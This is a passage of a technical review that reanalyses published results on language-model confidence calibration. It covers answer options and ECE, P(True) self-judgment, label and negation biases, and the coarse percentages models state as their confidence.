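The table shows results on SimpleQA. In each cell, the value before the arrow is for free-form answers and the value after it is for answers with options. We calculated the last column ourselves by adding the two columns before it.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
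| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% → 55.8% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 0.89 → 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% → 44.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% → 44.0% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% → 50.3% | 0.631 → 0.285 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% → 45.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
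| QwQ 32B | 7.6% → 51.7% | 0.680 → 0.253 | 0.76 → 0.77 |

Adding distractors (incorrect answer options) to the questions reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half for every model, and by 92% for GPT-4o. Chhikara drew on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives to their own answer, and concludes that distractors can also reduce overconfidence in language models.

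### Accuracy rose to meet the confidence

The last column suggests a different explanation. If a model's confidence is at least as high as its accuracy in every bin, ECE is just the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Accuracy plus ECE then gives the mean confidence. By this estimate, GPT-4o's confidence fell from 80% to 77% while its accuracy rose by 38 points. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy rose from 12% to 53% and confidence fell only from 82% to 80%. ECE therefore improved mainly because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. Considering the alternatives seems to have made the models only slightly more cautious, and Llama 4 Scout apparently became more confident.

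This is an inference from the published figures and could be wrong. One possible error is that a model may be underconfident in some bins, which would make the sum too high. But mean confidence and accuracy cannot differ by more than the ECE, so GPT-4o's mean confidence with options must lie between 70% and 77%. That is at most 10 points below the free-form estimate, and any underconfident bins in the free-form results would make the drop smaller.

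Second, models sometimes gave no real answer to the free-form questions. GPT-4o did this on 7.9% of them and Gemma 2 9B on 33.3%, but both almost always answered when they had options. The accuracy figures appear to count these replies as not correct, while ECE may leave them out. If it does, the free-form estimate would be 83% for GPT-4o and 88% for Gemma. Each is about 3 points higher than in the table, which doesn't change the overall pattern.

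Chhikara's results for different types of question fit the same explanation. These are the figures for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Question about | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | 20% → 60% | 0.62 → 0.23 | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| A number | 19% → 57% | 0.65 → 0.26 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| A person | 18% → 78% | 0.62 → 0.03 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| A place | 28% → 61% | 0.52 → 0.19 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

Across all nine models, ECE fell most on questions about people and least on questions about places when options were added. Chhikara suggests that options correct overconfidence when names are easy to confuse. For GPT-4 Turbo, however, estimated confidence was about the same for every type of question in both formats, so ECE fell most on questions about people because accuracy rose most on them.

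On the easier TriviaQA questions, adding answer options made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, but ECE also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. Overconfidence can explain only part of this ECE, although Chhikara attributes the increase to inflated confidence. In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers in that bin. Only about 4.5% of all answers were wrong, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.045 to the ECE, and the remaining 0.038 or more must come from underconfidence. We would expect this if accuracy had risen above confidence while confidence barely changed. The free-form prompt may have helped keep confidence at that level, since the highest confidence in its worked examples is only 91, given to Paris as the capital of France.

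Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern more generally in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The 11 models they tested tended to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are, because difficulty changed accuracy more than confidence. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, expressed as a slope. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, a slope of 1 means that its confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that its confidence adjusts fully. The average slope was 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models.

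Newer reasoning models might therefore adjust their confidence more when they see options. QwQ 32B, the one reasoning model in Chhikara's test, did not.

### How much of the gain is luck

Chhikara's accuracy figures with options include lucky guesses. The standard correction for guessing among four options lowers GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 64.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 47.4% to 29.9%. Both are far above the free-form figures of 35.1% and 8.5%, so blind guessing explains only part of the gain from adding options.

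Guessing alone can still lower ECE considerably. Suppose GPT-4o-mini knew only the 8.5% of answers it had produced unaided and picked at random on all other questions. Its accuracy with options would be

$$0.085 + 0.915 \times 0.25 = 0.31$$

If the model still stated a confidence of 83%, its ECE would fall from 0.75 to 0.52, even though it knew no more and was no better at assessing its own correctness. This drop of 0.23 is about half of the actual improvement. ECE should still use accuracy that is not corrected for guessing, because a lucky guess is a correct answer and calibrated confidence should include the chance of guessing correctly.

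Both models also got some questions wrong with options after answering them correctly without options. GPT-4o did this on 137 of the roughly 1,520 SimpleQA questions it had first answered correctly (9%), and GPT-4o-mini did it on 109 of about 366 (30%). Since GPT-4o-mini didn't choose the right answer even when it was listed, some of its free-form successes were probably unstable guesses or grading errors.

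### What a list adds

A list of options helps a model most obviously by including the right answer. In Chhikara's example, a model answered with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton had won a 2010 award, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. A model can't repeat that mistake if Hinton isn't on the list. It can also use partial knowledge to rule out some wrong options, which improves its odds if it has to guess.

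A list also makes the model weigh the candidates against each other. For *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, researchers generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and asked Qwen3-8B about each candidate separately. Its total confidence across the ten tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly, so it seems to have rated more candidates as plausible when it was less able to answer. Chhikara's results suggest that showing the candidates together does little to lower stated confidence, even though it should reveal that they conflict.

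Models can work out the right answer from the options even without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All of the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions, which is about 41% after correcting for guessing among four options. Asking the models to reason before answering raised their accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

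The researchers then read the written reasoning of three models and found that some of it relied on superficial clues. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". It correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

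In other cases, the models reasoned from real knowledge, recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements or trying to work out the missing question. On ARC, their reconstructed questions matched the real ones in meaning 83% of the time when the models chose the right option and 9% when they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but Balepur and colleagues found it consistent enough to use as soft evidence.

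Chhikara's lists could contain similar clues, because the right answers came from the datasets and GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong ones. Any difference in style would help a model choose correctly without knowing the fact. Testing the models on the options without the questions would show how large this advantage is.

### Whether ranking improves too

Chhikara reports ECE but not AUROC, so the experiment doesn't show whether options improve how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o would have had the same ECE of 0.037, but an AUROC of 0.5, if it had stated 77% confidence for every answer.

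Lucky guesses should actually lower AUROC when a question has options. Suppose a model knows half the answers, guesses the rest blindly, and always gives a higher score to the answers it knows. With free-form questions, its guesses are almost always wrong, so its AUROC is close to 1. With four options, it gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of those right answers are lucky guesses with the same low score as the wrong answers. Its AUROC is then

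$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

For a model that knows only a fifth of the answers, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC can therefore fall even when a model's self-knowledge is perfect in both formats.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, provide a paired test that includes AUROC. They gave four chat models the 14,042 MMLU questions both with lettered options and without any. They compared several scores, and all but P(True) in the table below require extra training:

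- Calibration-Tuning trains the model further to judge whether its own answers are right.
- LitCab trains one added layer to adjust the model's logits.
- CCPS trains a small classifier on signals such as how easily a disturbance to the model's internal state changes its answer.

The table gives accuracy and the AUROC of each score, averaged over the MMLU subjects. The free-form value again comes before the arrow.

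| Model | Accuracy | P(True) | Calibration-Tuning | LitCab | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% → 64.4% | 0.462 → 0.492 | 0.709 → 0.628 | 0.660 → 0.771 | 0.693 → 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.5% → 77.6% | 0.526 → 0.512 | 0.693 → 0.648 | 0.625 → 0.653 | 0.666 → 0.816 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.1% → 80.0% | 0.498 → 0.493 | 0.682 → 0.565 | 0.664 → 0.782 | 0.714 → 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.5% → 81.8% | 0.571 → 0.521 | 0.563 → 0.516 | 0.623 → 0.672 | 0.664 → 0.828 |

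Options improve ranking for some scores but not others. With options, LitCab and CCPS ranked answers better for all four models, Calibration-Tuning ranked them worse for all four, and P(True) stayed near chance. This may be because LitCab and CCPS work from the answer's tokens, and when the answer is a letter, one token contains the whole choice. P(True) and Calibration-Tuning instead use a separate judgment from the model. The training data also differed between formats, which may explain part of the difference.

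Options did not reliably improve calibration in this experiment either. With options, the ECE of P(True) and LitCab rose for all four models, while the ECE of CCPS fell slightly. For Qwen2.5 14B, LitCab's ECE rose from 0.344 to 0.456 even though its AUROC improved.

The free-form accuracies are probably too low. The free-form set has as many questions as the original, so it apparently keeps those that ask "which of the following" and make little sense without a list. Accuracy also depends on how answers are graded. Kim and Kang, who also tried a lettered version of two datasets, found that average accuracy fell from 49% to 39% when free-form answers had to match a reference answer exactly.

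### Rating the question or the answer

The format may also affect what a model should rate. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate either their uncertainty about the question or their confidence in their answer. Across five models and six benchmarks, rating uncertainty about the question gave a lower ECE for free-form answers, while rating confidence in the answer gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC for multiple choice. They suggest that uncertainty about the whole question is informative for free-form questions because many answers are possible. When given options, a model can be unsure about the subject but confident in its choice after eliminating the others.

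Their detailed results for three models are less consistent. Each cell gives the ECE from rating the question, then the ECE from rating the answer.

| Model | ComparisonQA (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | MATH-Perturb (free-form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089, 0.036 | 0.079, 0.103 | 0.521, 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.224, 0.195 | 0.283, 0.226 | 0.587, 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.331, 0.326 | 0.247, 0.261 | 0.473, 0.480 |

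On the free-form mathematics problems, rating the question lowered ECE by at most 0.022, and ECE stayed close to 0.5 either way. On StrategyQA, where the model also has a fixed set of answers, two of the three models did better when they rated the question. Zong and colleagues also used different benchmarks for each format, so the pattern could be due to the subject of the questions or to the presence of options.

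## Asking whether a proposed answer is true or false

Listing answer options makes a model's confidence easier to measure, but it also changes the question. P(True) avoids that change by letting the model answer freely, then asking it to judge whether its answer is true or false.

### From an answer to a score

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question in its own words, for example "It's Canberra".
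2. The researcher copies the question and the answer into a new prompt, with the answer labelled as a proposal. The prompt lists "(A) True" and "(B) False" and ends with "The proposed answer is:".
3. The model runs once over this prompt, and the researcher reads the probabilities of A and B as the next token.
4. Dividing the probability of A by the total for both letters gives P(True).

Asking a model whether a proposed answer is true or false turns a free-form answer into a lettered question with two options, so the model gives its judgment in one token. Each proposed answer gets its own P(True), the probability the model assigns to the "True" option. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" can therefore both score high instead of splitting probability between them, and a model can reject every candidate it sees.

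The score is only meaningful if the researcher reads the right tokens. Guo and colleagues, whose work on misread forecasts came up earlier, found a mistake of this kind in a public software library for uncertainty estimation. Its prompt offers (A) True and (B) False, but the library reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply. If $M$ is the total probability of "True" and "False", and $R$ is the share of it that goes to "True", the library's score is

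$$\ln p(\text{``True''}) = \ln M + \ln R$$

Only $R$ compares the two verdicts. If $M$ is 0.01 for one answer and 0.001 for another, the first gets a higher score even when $R$ is the same for both. On three Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, $M$ was below the researchers' warning level for every item. When the prompt quoted a lettered question, the models often seemed about to write C or D, which the true/false prompt doesn't offer. When the reply started with "The possible answer is (" and the probabilities of A and B were read next, all three models put enough probability on those two letters.

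### Other people's answers and the model's own

Kadavath and colleagues first tested the true/false format on answers that people had written. They paired each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench with its right answer and with a random wrong one. Their 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated on this mixture, except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school maths problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. This was harder, and with a fixed prompt P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, although the largest model still gave clearly higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues call this set-up zero-shot, but the prompt contained six general examples that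 did not come from the tests.

They suggest that a model's own answers are close to the borderline between those it would judge true and those it would judge false. A random distractor may be absurd, but a model generates an answer because it rates that answer as plausible. This would fit with the finding that smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. However, smaller models may also make more obvious mistakes, which would have the same effect.

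Adding 20 examples from the same test improved calibration considerably but did much less for AUROC. We would expect this if the examples mainly showed the model how often answers were right. Suppose a share $r$ of all proposed answers is right, and what the model knows about one answer multiplies its odds of being right by $e$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{True})}{1 - P(\text{True})} = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln e$$

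With $e = 3$, P(True) should be 0.75 when half of all answers are right ($r = 0.5$) and 0.43 when a fifth are ($r = 0.2$). A wrong estimate of $r$ shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount, which harms calibration but doesn't change how the answers rank. In the test with human-written answers, $r$ was always one half. With a model's own answers, $r$ is the model's accuracy, which varies between tasks. The fixed prompt had three true examples and three false ones, which may have pulled the scores towards 50%.

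### Showing the model its other attempts

Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them. In their example, the question is who the third US president was, and the five answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model then judges whether James Monroe is right.

This substantially improved the Brier score on the short-answer tasks, and combining it with 20 examples gave the best Brier scores of the methods compared. The gain was smaller for programs and written maths solutions, where the fixed prompt seemed better than 20 examples at picking out right answers with a cut-off of 0.5.

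Part of the gain may come from agreement among the samples. Jefferson appears twice in the list, which shows which answer the model tends to repeat. Two programs rarely match word for word, even when they do the same thing, so a list of five programs shows much less agreement.

In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared two question formats for having a model evaluate its own answers. The model either picked a letter from a list of the answers or replied yes or no to one answer at a time. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions, removed duplicates and used several methods to select and score a final answer. The GPT-3 model in the table had been further trained to follow instructions.

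| Method | Accuracy, PaLM-2 | AUROC, PaLM-2 | AUROC, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized string probability | 52.8% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Select from the list | 58.3% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Select, with "none of the above" added | 58.1% | 0.73 | – |
| Judge each answer alone | 59.1% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Judge each answer with the others shown | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Select, then judge the selected answer | 58.3% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
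| Select with "none" added, then judge | 58.1% | 0.75 | – |

PaLM-2 chose good answers when selecting from the list, but the probabilities of the letters it chose were nearly useless for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. A letter's probability falls when two listed answers are both right, and it can be high when all four are wrong. Judging each answer alone avoids both problems. The last method in the table subtracts the probability of "none of the above" from the probability of "yes". The result gives a useful ranking, but it is no longer the probability that an answer is right.

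Showing the other candidates lowered PaLM-2's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.69, although it had helped in the earlier experiments. Ren and colleagues had removed duplicate answers, so the list apparently no longer showed how often the model had given each one. If that information caused the earlier gain, removing it could explain the difference. The other candidates may also have included plausible misconceptions.

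The advantage of judging did not hold for every model and dataset. GPT-3's yes/no scores were no better than chance, and no method gave PaLM-2 an AUROC above 0.55 on summaries of Reddit posts. In the TruthfulQA prompt, the model had to judge whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", but the grader checked only whether it was truthful. The model could therefore be right to say "no" to a true but unhelpful answer that the grader marked correct.

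### Mistakes that a second look can catch

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether P(True) is worth the additional run when string probabilities are already available. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Each model's answer was the option whose text it gave the highest length-normalized probability, and the same model then judged that answer true or false. The table gives AUROC.

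| Model | ARC, normalized string | ARC, plain string | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA, normalized string | TruthfulQA, plain string | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
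| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers best for three of the five models. Qwen2.5 7B's error rate on the highest-scoring half of the questions was 12% with P(True) and 36% with length-normalized probability. On TruthfulQA, plain string probability beat P(True) for every model. TinyLlama usually gave wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones (AUROC 0.363).

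Phalod suggests that a model may notice a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief. A model that believes a misconception will probably rely on it again when checking its answer. This is only an interpretation, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways, and PaLM-2's AUROC of 0.74 shows that self-judgment can work on TruthfulQA.

The way the software chose answers may also have helped P(True). Length-normalized probability favors predictable phrases, so it can select an option that the model would reject if asked directly. Some of the errors on ARC-Challenge may have been of this kind, which P(True) would easily detect. The plain string scores also rank a different set of answers, because Phalod used plain string probability to select them.

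A second wording of the true/false prompt, which described the task as an audit, changed AUROC by at most 0.026 on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, so whether P(True) did better or worse than the length-normalized score depended on the wording. In some cases, P(True) improved the ranking but worsened ECE or the Brier score.

### Swapping the labels

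Kadavath and colleagues always listed "True" first in their prompts, as option (A). A high P(True) could therefore reflect belief in the answer or a preference for the letter A, the first option or the word "true". With the letter priors from the earlier example (0.7 for A and 0.3 for B), an answer that the model considers 50% likely to be right gets a P(True) of 0.70 if "True" is option A and 0.30 if it is option B. Within a single layout, a fixed preference affects calibration but not ranking, just as a wrong estimate of $r$ does.

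Few studies seem to have directly tested a label swap on factual answers. The most thorough related experiment concerns moral dilemmas, which have no agreed right answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved or opposed a course of action, and separately varied the order and labels of the replies. Huang scored each preference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect.

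Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly preferred the word "no" (−0.70) and, less strongly, the option printed last (−0.21). When Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition (+0.42). The usual yes/no comparison showed almost no bias in this model (−0.08, not distinguishable from zero).

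If a similar tendency affects factual judgments, swapping A and B won't remove it, because whichever letter labels it, "True" still means agreeing with the proposed answer. Detecting the tendency requires asking the reverse question, such as whether the proposed answer is false.

### Reversing the question

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. This test doesn't require the right answer. It also suggests a correction if a model has a constant lean $b$ towards "yes". When the model's underlying probability for the statement is $p$, its probabilities of "yes" to the statement, $s$, and to the negation, $n$, are

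$$s = p + b, \qquad n = (1 - p) + b$$

so $s + n - 1 = 2b$, and $p = (s + 1 - n)/2$ recovers the underlying probability.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied the test to 160 short texts, each of which had to receive exactly one of three labels. Some were pairs of sentences, and the label stated whether the second followed from the first. Others were medical research questions with passages from a study. For each text, the researchers asked whether each label applied and whether it did not apply, which made 480 pairs of questions.

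| Readout from Qwen3.8-27B | Mean distance from a sum of 1 | Mean of the sum minus 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |

The same model leaned towards "no" when the researchers read its first-token probabilities and slightly towards "yes" when it wrote its probabilities out, so the lean can't be a fixed property of what the model believes. The probabilities it wrote were also coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. They usually added up almost correctly, but when they didn't, they were far off.

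For the label "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first, the average first-token probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". The first implies an 11% chance of entailment, and the second implies 58%. The correction averages the two estimates to get $(0.11 + 1 - 0.42)/2 = 0.35$. This assumes a constant bias, but probabilities were on average 0.17 too low for negated statements and 0.10 too low for plain ones. They were 0.23 too low for statements of the form "the label is either X or Y", so the word "not" can't be the only cause of the error.

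Even among the pairs with the most confident first answers, the average distance was 0.272. Jev, the commercial decision model, did much better with an average of 0.064, and Li and colleagues cite work in which GPT-5 passed a similar test almost perfectly. However, a model can have a perfect sum and still be wrong, for example by giving 0.9 to a false answer and 0.1 to its negation.

The 0.293 shows that a yes/no probability can depend heavily on which side of the question the researcher asks about. It is not an error rate for P(True) on a model's own answers, because these questions were about labels for supplied texts.

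### Do models lean towards yes or no?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five chat models that classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. Some prompts offered a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", some asked whether the model agreed that a clause was valid, and some asked whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models were biased towards answering "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

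The published counts don't support this well. A consistent model should say "no" to exactly one of the agree and disagree versions of each question, so its "no" totals for the two versions should add up to 3,394, the number of English questions.

| Model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | Sum as a share of 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 74% |
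| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 102% |

By this test, four models said "yes" too often and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. Braun instead compared every count of "no" with how often the model had chosen the second option, such as "void", in the neutral question. That comparison works for the agree version. In the disagree version, "no" means "valid", so the count of "no" should be compared with the number of "valid" answers to the neutral question. All five models said "no" less often than they had answered "valid".

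The counts fit better with a tendency to reject the proposed classification, since all five models rejected it more often in both versions than in the neutral question. They might also reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral question, which was always the classification that the other versions proposed. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses factual correctness more directly than legal classification does, with yes/no questions and questions about whether a proposed answer is right. It sorts them by whether the model already knows the relevant fact, because a "no" can be reasonable when it doesn't. For example, a proposed capital for an unfamiliar country is more likely to be wrong than right. Only a "no" to a fact the model knows is clear evidence of bias.

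### The same answer in a different turn

A chat template marks whether an answer came from the model or the user, while a base model's input has no explicit marker of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this marking affects self-assessment in the six open chat models from their study of letter probabilities. For each MMLU question, they presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the model's turn or in the user's. They then measured the model's confidence using P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

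Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. For P(True), the difference ranged from 0.070 in Qwen3 30B to 0.312 in Gemma 3 4B, and was 0.076 in GPT-5.2. It averaged 0.195 on school maths problems and 0.075 on MMLU questions without options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model is more confident in an answer in its own turn because it would have written something else if it had been unsure. However, the researchers inserted every option, including the wrong ones, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The experiment therefore shows that where an answer appears affects a model's confidence in it, but the effect may differ for answers the model wrote itself.

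In the percentage and phrase versions, one prompt also asked the model to rate "your answer" and the other "the answer". The user's prompt introduced the text as a question "with answer" and didn't say that the user believed the answer. The model's lower confidence on that prompt is therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions.

The proposed fix is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is. This requires no training and resembles the original P(True) procedure, which also presents the answer as a proposal in a new prompt. The table shows average results for the six models on MMLU.

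| Method | ECE, base model | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier, model's turn | Brier, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The repair lowered the average error for every method, but P(True) remained about twice as badly calibrated as in the base models. The repair's effect also varied widely between models. The ECE of P(True) fell from 0.113 to 0.022 in Llama 3.1 70B but only from 0.214 to 0.212 in Qwen3 4B.

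These figures don't show that the models became better at recognizing right answers. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% in the user's turn, depending on the method. With totals this high, almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce ECE. A model that answered 25% every time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of

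$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.25)^2 + 0.75 \times (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.1875$$

After the repair, the average Brier score of P(True) was still worse than this, and the phrases' average was only slightly better. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) score was clearly better, at 0.116. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC. Also, three quarters of the answers in their MMLU test were wrong by design. In ordinary use, a model judges only the answer it chose, which is right much more often, so lowering its confidence by the same amount could help less or even make it underconfident.

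## Asking the model to state its confidence

Measuring P(True) requires either token probabilities or many repeated verdicts, while stated confidence needs only one reply. Whether answers the model rates at 90% are correct about 90% of the time depends on the request, the scale and the model's training.

### What a stated percentage is

Suppose a model has answered "Canberra" and must now write a percentage, which it generates like any other text. It might give "95" a probability of 0.5, "90" 0.3 and "80" 0.2, and near a temperature of zero the program prints "95". If $x$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $c$ the stated confidence, the probability of the whole reply is

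$$p(a, c \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, a)$$

The first factor is the answer-string probability, and the second is the probability of writing a particular number $c$ after that answer. This procedure doesn't make $c$ equal to $p(a \mid x)$ or to the chance that the answer is right, so a model can write "95%" after an answer it would give in only one run out of five.

Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B and found information about correctness in the model's internal state that its stated confidence hardly reflected. Training could teach a model to use that information when it states its confidence.

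### Early results

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this method in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, with targets based on whether its answers were right. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues got chat models to state their confidence using only a prompt, and found it better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) summarizes both papers as finding that highly capable models give well-calibrated estimates.

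Chat training can push a model's token probabilities close to 1, so its stated confidence can be better calibrated than those probabilities and still be badly calibrated.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). According to Jhang's summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), most of the confidence levels that models stated were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of 5.

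Tian and colleagues also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, such as Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%, which makes the model list alternatives to its answer. According to Jhang, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE on science questions and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA. The probabilities often add up to more than 1. Forcing them to sum to 1 helped on several datasets with a fixed set of answers, but made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse on olympiad mathematics. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* found that simply asking for one answer and one number was competitive with more complex prompts in many cases.

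Jhang also tested a way to avoid extreme probabilities. Models estimated the probability of a hypothesis before and after reading one new sentence, giving either a single number or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of replies at the ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, it also reduced how much the probability changed after the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. The hypotheses had no known correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show which method was better calibrated.

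### A few round numbers

Newer models still use very little of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model had to give its answer and its confidence in the same reply, with confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

| Model | Most common number | Its share of replies | Share of the top three numbers | Accuracy | ECE |
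|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 76% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 79% | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 72% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 68% | 0.17 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Those answers alone contribute about $0.684 \times 0.21 = 0.14$ to its ECE, which is nearly all of it. A user also can't use the scores to pick out the safest half of Gemini's answers, because more than half are tied at the top score.

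Dai and Wang report AUROC values from 0.74 to 0.88 and conclude that even these few confidence scores rank answers usefully. Gemini's AUROC of 0.79 is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it scored 100 and on 78% of all its answers, a score of 100 carried almost no information, and AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. The figures are averages over three datasets, which might explain part of the conflict.

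They then changed the scale and measured the results with meta-d′. They chose a cut-off, such as 0.9 after rescaling all numbers to run from 0 to 1. If $H$ is the share of right answers above the cut-off and $F$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

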